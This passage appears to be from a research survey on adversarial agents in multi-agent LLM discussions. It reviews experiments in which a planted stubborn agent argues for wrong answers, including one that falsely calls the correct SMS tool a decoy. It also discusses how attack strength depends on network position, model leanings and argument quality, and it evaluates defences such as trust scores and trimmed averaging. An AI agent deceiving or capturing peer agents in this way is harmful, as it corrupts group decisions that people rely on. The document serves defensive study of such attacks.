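Dhayalkar also ran 640 real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four layouts, with each agent reading one neighbour per round. Depending on the model, the range of opinions widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds. When Dhayalkar applied pure averaging to the same starting opinions and sequence of meetings, the range never widened.

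The groups discussed two of the myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. The average final confidence in them was 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.14 for Llama. Changing the layout moved this figure by at most 0.11, and changing the model by up to 0.82. In the single exchanges, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B had shifted slightly downward on false claims, so a small average shift there doesn't reliably predict even which way a group will move.

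The results for 10,000 agents come from simulations without language models. Each simulated agent looks up its next opinion in a table of the measured exchanges, with interpolation between entries. Under averaging, a group that starts 0.1 higher than another should end 0.1 higher. After 30 simulated rounds, the two groups ended at about the same opinion for the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, and the higher group ended 0.02 to 0.05 higher for four of the others. Wording also had a large effect, with simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B ending at 0.30 if all messages were assertive and 0.61 if all were hedged. Dhayalkar measured the effect of wording in single exchanges, but the real groups used only neutral messages, so the effect on a group's final opinion is still a prediction.

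The data don't fully support the title's claim about topology. In the simulations, a standard measure of network connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. Averaging predicts the same result, because connectivity controls how fast a group agrees, and thousands of randomly placed opinions have nearly the same average on any layout. Yazici and colleagues found that speed depended on the network. Neither set of experiments placed a single attacker at a chosen position, where layout should matter most.

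### Debate that leaves expected belief unchanged

Research on accuracy gives some support to the idea that discussion doesn't shift the average. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks its answer at random in proportion to the counts, then adds one to the count of every answer it reads. If its counts total A and it reads m answers, its expected belief in the right answer becomes

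(A p + m p̄) / (A + m),

where p is its current belief and p̄ is the average belief of the agents it reads. When the two are equal, the expected belief stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. The formula is also a weighted average. On average, then, these agents follow the DeGroot model, except that the weight on peers shrinks as the counts build up.

To test this, Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven question sets with two small models. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat across rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote was right 77% of the time before debate and 74% after two rounds.

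Averaging over many questions weakens this evidence. If a leaning raises belief on questions where the model's knowledge is sound and lowers it on others, overall accuracy can stay flat even though belief drifts on every question. The shifts Dhayalkar reports on true and false claims follow this pattern.

The theorem also assumes that agents and their peers hold equal beliefs on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) limits its conclusion to groups of similar agents that all read each other. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's own critique of the discussion to its counts and proves that belief then drifts toward the right answer if the critique favours that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) finds a similar drift when confident answers get more weight, if confident agents are more often right. An attacker that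 reports high confidence in a wrong answer could reverse that drift.

A stubborn attacker also breaks the condition of equal beliefs. Suppose a group has five benign agents and one attacker who always gives the same wrong answer. All six read everyone's answers, including their own, and each benign agent's counts start at a total of six. The benign agents' expected belief in the right answer falls to 71% of its starting value after ten rounds and to 49% after 100. The attacker still wins over the group eventually, but far more slowly than with fixed weights, because each new message shifts an agent's belief less as its counts grow.

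### Why the Friedkin–Johnsen equation can still fit

Abedini and colleagues report an R² of up to 0.98 for the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which seems to contradict these findings. The most likely explanation is that the starting opinions came from different sources. In their experiments, an agent's first opinion was the answer it gave alone, which already reflected what the model had learned. If the initial opinion matches the model's built-in leaning, the equation fits whichever of the two the agent is pulled toward. Yazici, Probine and Dhayalkar instead assigned the starting opinions, which were often contrary to what the model would have written unprompted.

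The type of question adds to this difference. On an everyday factual question, a model's solo answer usually matches its leaning. But an agent that has to defend bitcoin against its model's leaning is influenced by two different opinions.

The results of Pokharel and Dantu mostly agree with this explanation. Their agents also started from solo answers, and a separate leaning didn't improve the predictions for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The exception was the Llama family, which Abedini and colleagues didn't test, though they did test larger models from the other two families. The two R² values aren't comparable. When Pokharel and Dantu scored the Friedkin–Johnsen equation on changes between rounds, its R² was only 0.30 to 0.37 on the data used to fit it.

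A weak leaning also takes time to show. At a weight of 0.02 per round, it moves a group 18% of the way toward the built-in opinion in ten rounds and 80% of the way in 80, so a fit to a ten-round discussion could easily miss it. This delay can't explain the much larger weights that Probine and colleagues found in discussions of about ten time steps.

Model size seems less important. Dhayalkar and Probine tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the smallest model Abedini and colleagues tested has 14 billion. But Pokharel and Dantu found their strongest leaning in a model with 70 billion. None of these studies assigned opposite starting opinions to the models that Abedini and colleagues used, so the question is still open.

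### What a leaning does to an attack

In the equations, a built-in leaning acts like a second stubborn agent whom everyone reads. Suppose each benign agent gives a weight of a to an attacker fixed at s, a weight of k to the leaning b, and the rest to benign agents, itself included. If the benign agents settle on an opinion x, then

x = a s + k b + (1 − a − k) x, and so x = (a s + k b) / (a + k).

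If each benign agent puts a weight of 0.1 on the attacker's opinion, 0.1 on the built-in leaning and 0.8 on its benign peers, the group settles halfway between the attacker's opinion and the leaning. Without the leaning, the group would converge on the attacker's opinion.

Even a weak built-in leaning keeps the attacker from moving the group all the way to its opinion, but the amount of protection depends on the ratio of the leaning's weight to the attacker's. If the attacker's weight stays at 0.1, the group moves 91% of the way when the leaning's weight is 0.01 and 25% of the way when it is 0.3.

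The weights that Probine and colleagues fitted imply very strong protection against a stubborn attacker. In a complete network of six agents with those weights and no preference for similar opinions, a fully stubborn attacker would move the other five between 0.3% and 16% of the way to its opinion. However, the weights were fitted to agents playing social-media users with a stance to defend. Agents trying to solve a problem together may give each other's opinions much more weight.

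The earlier formulas for the attacker's share still hold when agents have a built-in leaning because, like the initial opinion, it stays fixed. The peer pull ψ becomes the neighbours' weight divided by the combined weight of the neighbours, the initial opinion and the leaning.

The network affects how far an attacker can move the other agents, even when a leaning determines where the group would end up without an attack. For example, suppose benign agents in a group of six give a weight of 0.5 to their own current opinion, 0.4 to their neighbours in equal parts and 0.1 to a leaning, so that ψ is 0.8. An attacker at the hub of a star moves the leaves 80% of the way to its opinion. In a complete network, it moves the others 44% of the way. From a leaf of a star, it moves the hub 33% of the way and the other leaves 26%.

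If an attacker argues for the same opinion as the built-in leaning and the benign agents have no anchoring, the group ends at that opinion with or without the attacker, which only gets it there sooner. The attacker and the leaning are more dangerous together when the agents start with the right answer and keep some attachment to it. In the next table, the right answer is at 1 and the attacker is at 0. Benign agents start at 1 and give a weight of 0.1 each to their initial opinion, the attacker and the leaning, when these are present, and the rest to benign agents.

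| Leaning | Final opinion without an attacker | Final opinion with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Toward the right answer | 1 | 0.67 |
| Toward the attacker's answer | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The attacker moves the group least in the last row, but that is the only row where it pushes the final opinion below one half, because the built-in leaning has already brought the opinion most of the way down. A study that measures only how far the attacker moves opinions would rate this attack as the weakest of the three.

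An attacker that can choose among several wrong answers should therefore pick the one the model is already most likely to give. It could find that answer by putting the question to a copy of the same model, without knowing anything about the network. Experiments that assign the attacker a randomly chosen wrong answer may underestimate this attack. Experiments that count only questions the group gets right without an attacker may also underestimate it, because they leave out many of the questions on which the model's built-in leaning is wrong.

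## Experiments with a stubborn agent planted in the group

The formulas for the attacker's share depend on weights that are hard to measure. A more direct method is to plant an agent that never changes its answer and compare the outcome of the discussion with that of a group without such an agent.

Suppose five benign agents would agree on 0.8 by themselves, and a planted agent stays at 0.

| Outcome | What the benign agents do | Example |
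|---|---|---|
| Capture | All end at the planted agent's opinion | 0 |
| Partial shift | They move toward it but stop short | 0.5 |
| Fragmentation | They no longer agree with each other | Two near 0.1, three near 0.8 |
| Rejection | They end where they would have ended anyway | 0.8 |

Averages over many discussions can hide which of these happened. If a third of the benign agents end with a wrong answer, the attacker may have persuaded every agent in a third of the groups and none in the rest, or one or two agents in every group. Experiments also need a control group without a planted agent, because disagreement can have other causes. Abedini and colleagues cite *Can AI agents agree?* by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) as evidence that groups may fail to agree even without an adversary.

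### How often one attacker in six changes the answers

Abedini and colleagues give one of six agents a randomly chosen wrong answer. They instruct this attacker to hold the answer as its own view and argue for it over ten rounds, and they set its persuasiveness to the highest level. The average attack success rate is 0.65 when the attacker is the hub of a star network, 0.24 when it is a leaf, and 0.33 in a complete network. These averages cover six models, two question sets and four combinations of traits for the benign agents.

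The order matches what the formulas for the attacker's share predict, and it is fairly consistent. The hub attacker does better than the attacker in a complete network in 47 of the 48 individual comparisons. The averages are also close to the shares calculated earlier for a peer pull of 0.5 (0.58, 0.31 and 0.23), but this is probably a coincidence, since the averages and the shares measure different things.

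The models differ a great deal. The next table averages each model's results over the question sets and traits.

| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

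In the complete network, two models give in about two thirds of the time and the other four between 9% and 24% of the time, and none is close to the average of 33%. Abedini and colleagues also list rates of 0% to 14% without an attacker, so for GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B the attack adds less than ten percentage points unless the attacker is the hub. All six are light or mid-sized models from 2025 and early 2026, and the flagship models of late 2026 may behave differently.

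When the stubborn agent is the hub, a leaf can't see that four other agents reached a different answer from the hub's. The experiment therefore partly measures how often one agent can talk another out of a correct answer in five separate two-agent conversations. The complete network and the leaf attack are better tests of how a lone dissenter affects a group.

The success rate counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the attacker didn't argue for that wrong answer, so it can't separate capture from fragmentation. The one full transcript that Abedini and colleagues print shows a clear capture. The agents had to choose a software tool that can send a text message and check an account balance, and the right choice was SMS_v2. The attacker, a leaf, claimed that SMS_v2 was a decoy and that the real tool was petFood. The agents saw only the tools' names, so they couldn't check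 the claim.

After one round, the hub gave petFood a probability of 0.8, even though the other four leaves had all answered correctly. If every benign agent had given petFood about 0.1 beforehand, as one of the printed answers does, the hub would have needed to put 78% of its weight on the attacker to reach 0.8 by averaging. Weighting the five leaves equally would give the attacker at most 20%. The equation can describe this discussion if the attacker's weight is set high enough, but we could not have predicted that weight from the network alone, because it came from what the attacker wrote.

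*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from other debate experiments. A single persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. This rise in agreement suggests that the adversary captured the group, since a fragmented group would agree less.

### Agreeable agents and the majority

Abedini and colleagues vary two traits of the benign agents through their prompts: how agreeable they are and how persuasively they argue. (Their table of results calls the first trait "stubbornness", but the prompts and the direction of the effect both fit agreeableness.) Averaged over the six models, the success rates are:

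| Benign agents' agreeableness | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Persuasiveness has a smaller effect. When the benign agents have medium instead of low persuasiveness, the rate falls from 0.69 to 0.61 against a hub, from 0.37 to 0.28 in a complete network, and from 0.25 to 0.23 against a leaf. The table includes no settings with low agreeableness, so these averages leave out the most resistant groups.

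For some models, the prompt matters as much as the network. In a complete network, Gemini 3 Flash gives in to the stubborn agent 97% of the time under the weakest prompt setting and 16% under the strongest. The model's average of 0.66 is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in either setting.

Two language models are exceptions to this pattern, and their results are hard to reconcile with averaging. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, more agreeable agents have a higher peer pull, which raises the attacker's share in every position. But making GPT-OSS-120B more agreeable raises the attacker's success rate from 0.21 to 0.95 when the attacker is the hub, and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.05 in a complete network. With GPT-5 mini, the rate likewise rises from 0.47 to 0.83 when the attacker is the hub and falls from 0.16 to 0.03 in a complete network.

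A simple explanation is that these agents side with the majority. In a complete network of six, a benign agent reads messages from four honest peers and one attacker, so an agreeable agent will stay with the right answer. In a star with the attacker at the hub, each leaf reads only the attacker's message, so siding with the majority means siding with the attacker. The high-agreeableness prompt encourages this, because it includes an instruction to shift more when several peers agree. But Gemini 3 Flash received the same prompt, and the attacker's success rate in a complete network rose from 0.40 to 0.93 as the agents became more agreeable. The Gemini agents were evidently swayed more by the attacker's argument than by those of four honest peers, while agents using the two OpenAI models were not.

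Some models, then, usually reject the attacker's position when the attacker doesn't control what everyone reads. Prompts can also encourage rejection. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* pairs a team leader with an adviser that gives misleading advice, and counts how often the leader rejects the wrong answer, accepts it or reaches no decision. The leader's standard instructions include a warning about the adviser. The rejection rate therefore describes an agent that already knows whom to distrust, unlike the benign agents of Abedini and colleagues.

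### Fixed minorities in groups of fifty

Planting several stubborn agents can show how the effect grows with their number. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran live groups of 50 agents using Llama 3.2, which they list as an 8-billion-parameter model. In each of ten rounds, every agent read every other agent's opinion and written justification. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and an agent could move at most one step per round. Between zero and ten stubborn agents stayed at +2 throughout, writing a new justification each round. The others started at −1, 0 or 1, so their average could rise by about 2 at most.

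Berjawi and colleagues compare the results with a Friedkin–Johnsen baseline whose anchoring they set at 0.5 rather than fitting it to the discussions. The last column below is a new calculation with the same equation, using anchoring of 0.05, no inertia and equal attention to all peers.

| Fixed agents | Shift on AI safety regulation | Shift on the other three topics | Published baseline | Baseline with anchoring of 0.05 |
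|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.78 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 to 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.05 to 1.55 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.51 to 1.88 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.62 to 1.79 | 0.43 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 to 1.92 | 0.47 | 1.49 |

With ten fixed agents, the others end within 0.14 of the extreme on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, so they are effectively captured. On AI safety regulation, they shift substantially but stop 0.50 short of the extreme.

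Berjawi and colleagues claim more than their baseline supports when they conclude that discussion in language amplifies a minority's influence beyond what the classical model predicts. With weaker anchoring, the same equation reproduces the AI safety result for ten fixed agents and comes close for six and eight. But it predicts twice the observed shift for two, so it gets the shape of the curve wrong. The live groups resisted a very small minority more than averaging allows, then gave way quickly as the minority grew. Agents that pay attention to how many peers hold a view would produce a curve like this.

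The other three topics are harder to interpret, because the groups moved a third of the way to the extreme with no fixed agents. The fixed agents argued for the side the model already leaned toward. On climate change, the shift was slightly smaller with two fixed agents than with none. Berjawi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with fixed agents at −2, which would show how hard it is to move a group against its leaning.

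### Ten thousand simulated agents that don't follow

Dhayalkar gets nearly the opposite result from the lookup-table simulations of 10,000 agents. Every agent hears one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. In some runs, up to 10% of the agents stay fixed at 0.95 confidence that the claim is true. Two of the four claims are myths, so the fixed agents apparently defend a falsehood in those cases.

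Raising the proportion of fixed agents from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15. The shift would have been much larger if the other agents had moved halfway to their neighbour's opinion at each meeting. Under that rule, one meeting in ten is with a fixed agent and closes half the gap, so the average gap shrinks by 5% a round and by about 79% over 30 rounds. A group that started at 0.5 would have risen to about 0.85, so stopping too soon does not explain the small effect.

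Agreement, on the other hand, often collapsed.

| Model | Runs that reached agreement, no fixed agents | With 10% fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% |

Dhayalkar interprets this as fragmentation, in which stubborn agents break up the group but fail to capture it. But some of the collapse may come from how the simulation scores agreement. A run counts as agreement if the standard deviation of the final opinions is below 0.12. If that calculation includes the fixed agents, and the other 90% agree perfectly on some value v, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − v), which is above 0.12 whenever v is below 0.55. The other agents could then unanimously reject the fixed agents' view, and the group would still fail the test and look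 fragmented.

The figures partly fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, whose simulated groups end highest of the six models, lose the least agreement. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement collapsed but polarisation, which Dhayalkar defines as more than 20% of agents near each end of the opinion scale, did not rise. This would happen if 10% of agents stood apart from everyone else, because they would lower agreement but be too few to meet the 20% threshold.

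Llama's fall to 0% needs a further explanation, because its groups end high on the true claim, close to the fixed agents. Some ordinary agents probably scattered. Random meetings could be the cause, since in any round about a tenth of the ordinary agents have just heard a fixed agent and moved, while the rest haven't. A plot of only the ordinary agents' opinions would show how much they fragmented.

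A clearer case of fragmentation comes from simulated social networks in which attackers try to cause it. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) pushes selected users to the extreme of whichever side they already favour and makes them post more often. In one version, these users' opinions then stay fixed. A small number of well-placed manipulators noticeably increased polarisation across different networks. The paper measures polarisation as the variance of all users' opinions, including the manipulators', so moving the manipulators to the extremes produces some of the increase before anyone reads a post. The result is compatible with averaging models, which also predict lasting disagreement when stubborn agents hold opposite views.

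### Why a fixed minority succeeds in some experiments and fails in others

The findings of capture and fragmentation conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. The 0.65 figure comes from an attacker at the hub, where it controls everything the other agents read. Without the hub, the attacker's average success rate was between 0.05 and 0.24 for four of the six models that Abedini and colleagues tested, so the agents mostly rejected its answer. The two groups of experiments also measure different things. A 0.15 rise in average confidence reverses a group's answer if it goes from 0.45 to 0.60, but not if it goes from 0.15 to 0.30.

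Dhayalkar's fixed agents also had limited room to move some groups, because they always pushed upward and the two smallest Qwen models ended above 0.9 even with neutral messages. However, four of the models ended below 0.5 on the myths, and those groups moved little despite having plenty of room to rise.

Differences in exposure don't explain the rest. The single attacker in a complete network of six writes one in five of the messages that a benign agent reads, while Dhayalkar's fixed agents write about one in ten. But when Berjawi and colleagues put four to six fixed agents in a group, the proportion is nearly the same as Dhayalkar's. On AI safety regulation, those groups moved further than groups without fixed agents, by between a third and three fifths of the available distance. Reading all the messages at once instead of one per round could affect a language model's response, though the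 expected influence is the same if agents average the opinions they read.

Model size is also unlikely to explain Dhayalkar's result. Berjawi and colleagues used a small Llama model, and Dhayalkar's simulations included one of about the same size. Of the models Abedini and colleagues tested, the smallest was fooled most often, both in a complete network and when the adversary was a leaf. If small models were harder to capture, we would expect to find the same in the other experiments, and we don't.

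Training for step-by-step reasoning may matter more than size. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models hold on to their initial beliefs much better than other models, and that they become far more persuasive when they share their reasoning with the other agent. Such a model could therefore make an attacker more persuasive but also make the rest of the group harder to persuade, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger when every agent uses the same model.

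The studies also differ in what the stubborn agents send. In Dhayalkar's measurements, a peer's message contains a number in a fixed sentence, sometimes with a remark about how sure the peer is, but never with a reason. The lookup table also has no memory, so a simulated agent that hears a fixed agent for the tenth time responds as it did the first time. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the attackers write an argument for the specific question and answer their peers' objections. Berjawi and colleagues' fixed agents write new justifications every round.

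Better arguments seem to make an attack stronger. Kraidia and colleagues found that the adversary did more damage when it drafted several arguments and sent the best one, or when it added retrieved documents to its case, even poor-quality ones.

Stubbornness alone may persuade less than a good argument from an agent that is willing to change its verdict. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debate what is wrong with a plant in a photograph. Nobody planted a stubborn agent, but Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the less accurate of the three. The other two models cited its reasoning for 446 changes of verdict, while GPT-4.1, which did change its own verdict, was cited for 899. These counts rely on the models' own explanations of why they changed, which may not give the real cause.

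Built-in leanings could explain the rest of Dhayalkar's result. Suppose each round pulls an agent 20% of the way toward a leaning of 0.3. If one meeting in ten is with a fixed agent, whose opinion gets half weight, the fixed agents pull it an average of 5% of the way toward 0.95 each round. The agent settles at about 0.43, only 0.13 above its leaning. Live Llama agents may have leanings just as strong, but on three of the topics that Berjawi and colleagues chose, the fixed agents pushed toward the side the Llama agents already favored.

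The written argument is the most plausible single cause, but no experiment so far has changed the argument and nothing else.

### An experiment that would decide

The test needs live agents from a model that already appears on one side of the conflict, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of 20 would include two fixed agents, giving the same 10% as in the simulations, and everyone would read everyone. The ordinary agents would write reasons as usual. Only the fixed agents' messages would vary:

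- a number and no reason
- a number with a stock argument of ordinary length, reused on every question
- a number with an argument written for the question and for the objections raised so far

The stock argument matters because a tailored message is also a longer one, and length alone might attract attention.

Each group would run twice from the same solo answers, once with the fixed agents at 0.05 and once at 0.95. Dividing the difference between the ordinary agents' two final averages by 0.9 gives the fixed agents' combined influence without fitting an equation. Because the solo answers and the leaning are the same in both runs, the comparison also separates an attacker's effect from that of a leaning in the same direction. A third run without fixed agents would show how much the group disagrees by itself. The scores should exclude the fixed agents, which avoids the problem with Dhayalkar's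 test of agreement, and they should be based on stated opinions. Berjawi and colleagues found that ordinary agents adopted the fixed agents' wording even when their opinions had moved only moderately, so a score based on the text could indicate capture when opinions had only partly shifted.

If the tailored arguments capture the group and the bare numbers don't, the influence weight depends on the message, and a weight measured in one discussion won't predict the next. If bare numbers work nearly as well, the lookup table leaves out something about live discussion, and memory is the first thing to check. If none of the three messages moves the ordinary agents much, the earlier captures were probably due more to prompts that told the benign agents to be agreeable, or to topics on which the model already favored the attacker's position.

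Running the same design on Gemini 3 Flash would be a useful second step. Its groups gave in almost completely under one prompt and mostly held out under another, so changing the argument could measurably raise or lower how much they give in.

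## Ways to reduce a stubborn agent's influence

A designer can change three quantities in the formulas for the attacker's share: the number of benign agents, their peer pull ψ, and the weight w_a they give the attacker. Abedini and colleagues test a defence for each. In an older method from control engineering, each agent ignores the most extreme opinions it hears.

### More benign agents

Abedini and colleagues tested five models in groups of four to eight agents, with one attacker in each group. The attack success rate generally fell as the groups grew, and it fell least when the attacker was the hub. They show the rates in bar charts without exact values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

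The direction of the change matches the equation if agents divide their attention equally. Against a hub, however, the equation predicts no gain for the benign agents, and the success rate includes only those agents. The small gain against a hub may come from how the questions were chosen. A question counts only if every benign agent answers it correctly without an attacker. This is harder for seven agents than for three, so the larger groups may have faced easier questions.

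The main drawback of adding agents is the extra computation. In a complete network, four agents read a total of 12 messages per round, while eight read 56. Larger groups may also agree less often. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites experiments in which this happened when agents had to settle on a number. An attacker could also compromise some of the new agents. If a tenth of all agents are hostile regardless of the group's size, equal attention still gives them about a tenth of everyone's weight in a large group.

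### Agents that resist their peers

Stronger anchoring or more inertia reduces peers' influence on an agent. Abedini and colleagues suggest strengthening anchoring with strict system prompts and verified databases, and adding inertia by instructing agents to examine peers' claims critically. Less agreeable prompts lowered the attacker's average success rate, but they helped Ministral only a little and raised the rate for the two OpenAI models unless the attacker was the hub.

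Abedini and colleagues also list persuasive benign agents under this heading and report that persuasiveness gave the most consistent improvement. In the equation, however, a persuasive benign agent reduces the attacker's weight without changing how strongly peers influence its listeners overall.

The drawback of low peer pull is that it weakens every agent's influence. The table shows the final opinions of five agents that start with the same opinion in a complete network with a sixth agent that never changes its opinion. Opinions are expressed as the probability of the right answer.

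| Five agents start at | The sixth agent | Final opinion at ψ = 0.5 | Final opinion at ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | An attacker fixed at 0 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | A peer who is right, fixed at 1 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

At ψ = 0.5, the five agents keep their initial answer in both cases, even though it is wrong in the second. At ψ = 0.9, they adopt the attacker's wrong answer in the first case and the peer's right answer in the second. Resistant agents also keep more of their initial disagreements with each other.

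Abedini and colleagues call this the consensus-security trade-off. They add that a benign agent can skew the result by itself if it is stubborn and not very competent. However, they list one no-attacker rate per model and question set, not one for each level of agreeableness, so it is still unknown how much worse resistant groups do in ordinary discussions.

A prompt could in principle avoid the trade-off by making agents resist pressure but not evidence, which is the aim of the medium-agreeableness prompt. This works only to the extent that the model can tell a real flaw in its reasoning from an invented one. In the petFood discussion, the other agents could not check the attacker's claim, so access to the tools' documentation would probably have helped them more than extra stubbornness.

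### Trust scores from questions with known answers

Lowering w_a makes agents resist one speaker while still letting the others persuade each other. Abedini and colleagues do this with trust scores, which start at 0.5 for every agent. On a random fifth of the questions, a manager who knows the right answer checks each agent's solo answer and moves that agent's score toward 1 if the answer was right and toward 0 if it was wrong. The manager writes the scores beside the messages in the readers' prompts, which include an instruction to follow the most trusted peers rather than the majority.

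In another version, the agents first answer ten questions with known answers, and the manager then sets fixed scores based on the results. Each score is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets eight of the ten right scores 0.64.

The table gives success rates for an attacker that doesn't adapt to the defence, averaged over the three positions and both question sets.

| Model | No trust scores | Occasional updates | Scores fixed beforehand |
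|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Abedini and colleagues write that the rate fell consistently across all the models they tested, but their table shows that occasional updates raised it for MiniMax, from 0.10 to 0.16. The table also omits Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models that gave in most often in the main experiments.

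The update rule suggests one reason for the MiniMax result. The trust score of an agent that is always wrong falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after five checks and to zero after seven. With one check per five questions, seven checks take about 35 questions, or about a third of a 100-question set. Until then the attacker keeps some trust, while the other agents are already under instructions not to follow the majority. Following the majority may have protected MiniMax. Scores fixed beforehand distinguish the agents from the first question, and MiniMax improved with them. But a change of 0.06 could also be noise.

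Trust scores seem to do more than change w_a, because the formula for a hub attacker's share doesn't include w_a and that share still fell. GPT-5 mini had given in to a hub attacker about 39% of the time under the same prompts. With occasional updates, it averaged 2% over the three positions, so its rate against a hub must have dropped below 8%. Under the trust prompt, each agent must rank itself along with its peers, so a leaf that sees a low score beside the hub's message has a reason to keep its own answer. In the equation, this is a lower peer pull toward one speaker.

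An attacker that adapts can exploit scores fixed in advance, and continued checking recovers most of the loss.

The scheme needs a central manager and a supply of questions with known answers. Abedini and colleagues motivate their work with open networks of self-interested agents with no central authority, and they acknowledge that the defence changes this threat model. A company that runs all of its own agents could act as the manager, but it would still have to assume that accuracy on the test questions carries over to its real decisions, where the right answers aren't known.

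Abedini and colleagues state in the abstract of the ICML version that the defence doesn't sacrifice cooperative performance. The success rates in the March preprint can't establish this, because they measure only how often right answers turned wrong. They wouldn't show whether a group had stopped correcting its mistakes because it distrusted the member who noticed them.

Other designs judge each message or answer instead of checking it against an answer key. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores each message using the reading model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has separate evaluator agents score every answer and combines their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few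 dishonest evaluators can't move that point far, but the method requires most evaluators to be honest.

### Discarding the most extreme opinions

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a rule that agents can follow without a manager or an answer key. Each agent assumes that at most F of the agents it hears from are hostile, without knowing which. In the basic form of the rule, it discards the F highest and the F lowest opinions and averages the rest. A companion paper (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) mentions that engineers have used such rules to synchronise clocks and to gather robots in one place. An agent needs only the opinions it receives, while the analysis allows for attackers who know everything about the network.

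Suppose five benign agents in a complete network hold opinions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and F is 1. Every agent sorts all six opinions, including its own, and drops the lowest and the highest.

| Attacker's opinion | Opinions dropped | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 |

All the benign agents see the same list, so they agree after one round. From then on, the attacker is the only outlier and has no further effect. Moving the attacker's opinion from 0 to 1 changes the result by 0.10. If the agents averaged everything they heard, the same move would eventually change the result by 1.

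An attacker's opinion can survive trimming, as in the middle row, but only if it lies between the two discarded opinions, both from benign agents. Trimming therefore limits how far an attacker can move the group, but it can't remove a wrong value within the benign agents' range. It also works on one number at a time, so if agents trim a set of probabilities option by option, the results may no longer sum to 1 without rescaling.

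### Why a star can't use this rule

Trimming removes links as well as opinions, so the network needs spare links. LeBlanc and colleagues express this requirement with a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The slides in *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* summarise their condition that the network of normal agents has to be (F + 1)-robust when attackers may tell different peers different things.

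With one attacker, the benign agents must therefore form a 2-robust network. A complete network of n agents is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up, according to *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017). The five benign agents are therefore 3-robust, which is enough. If two of the six agents are hostile, the other four must be 3-robust but are only 2-robust.

A star is 1-robust, which *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) equates with having a spanning tree, a set of links through which one agent can reach all the others. It isn't 2-robust, because if the two groups are single leaves, each leaf has only one neighbour outside its group, the hub. A leaf sees only its own opinion and the hub's, so dropping the highest and the lowest removes both and there is nothing to average. If the leaf then falls back on its own opinion, the hub can't influence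 it, whether the hub is hostile or honest.

A network with many links may still fail to reach agreement if the links are in the wrong places. Suppose six honest agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Disconnecting this network requires removing three agents. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each agent sees three copies of its group's opinion, counting its own, and one opposing opinion, which it discards. The two groups therefore stay divided forever, even without an adversary.

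### When the outlier is right

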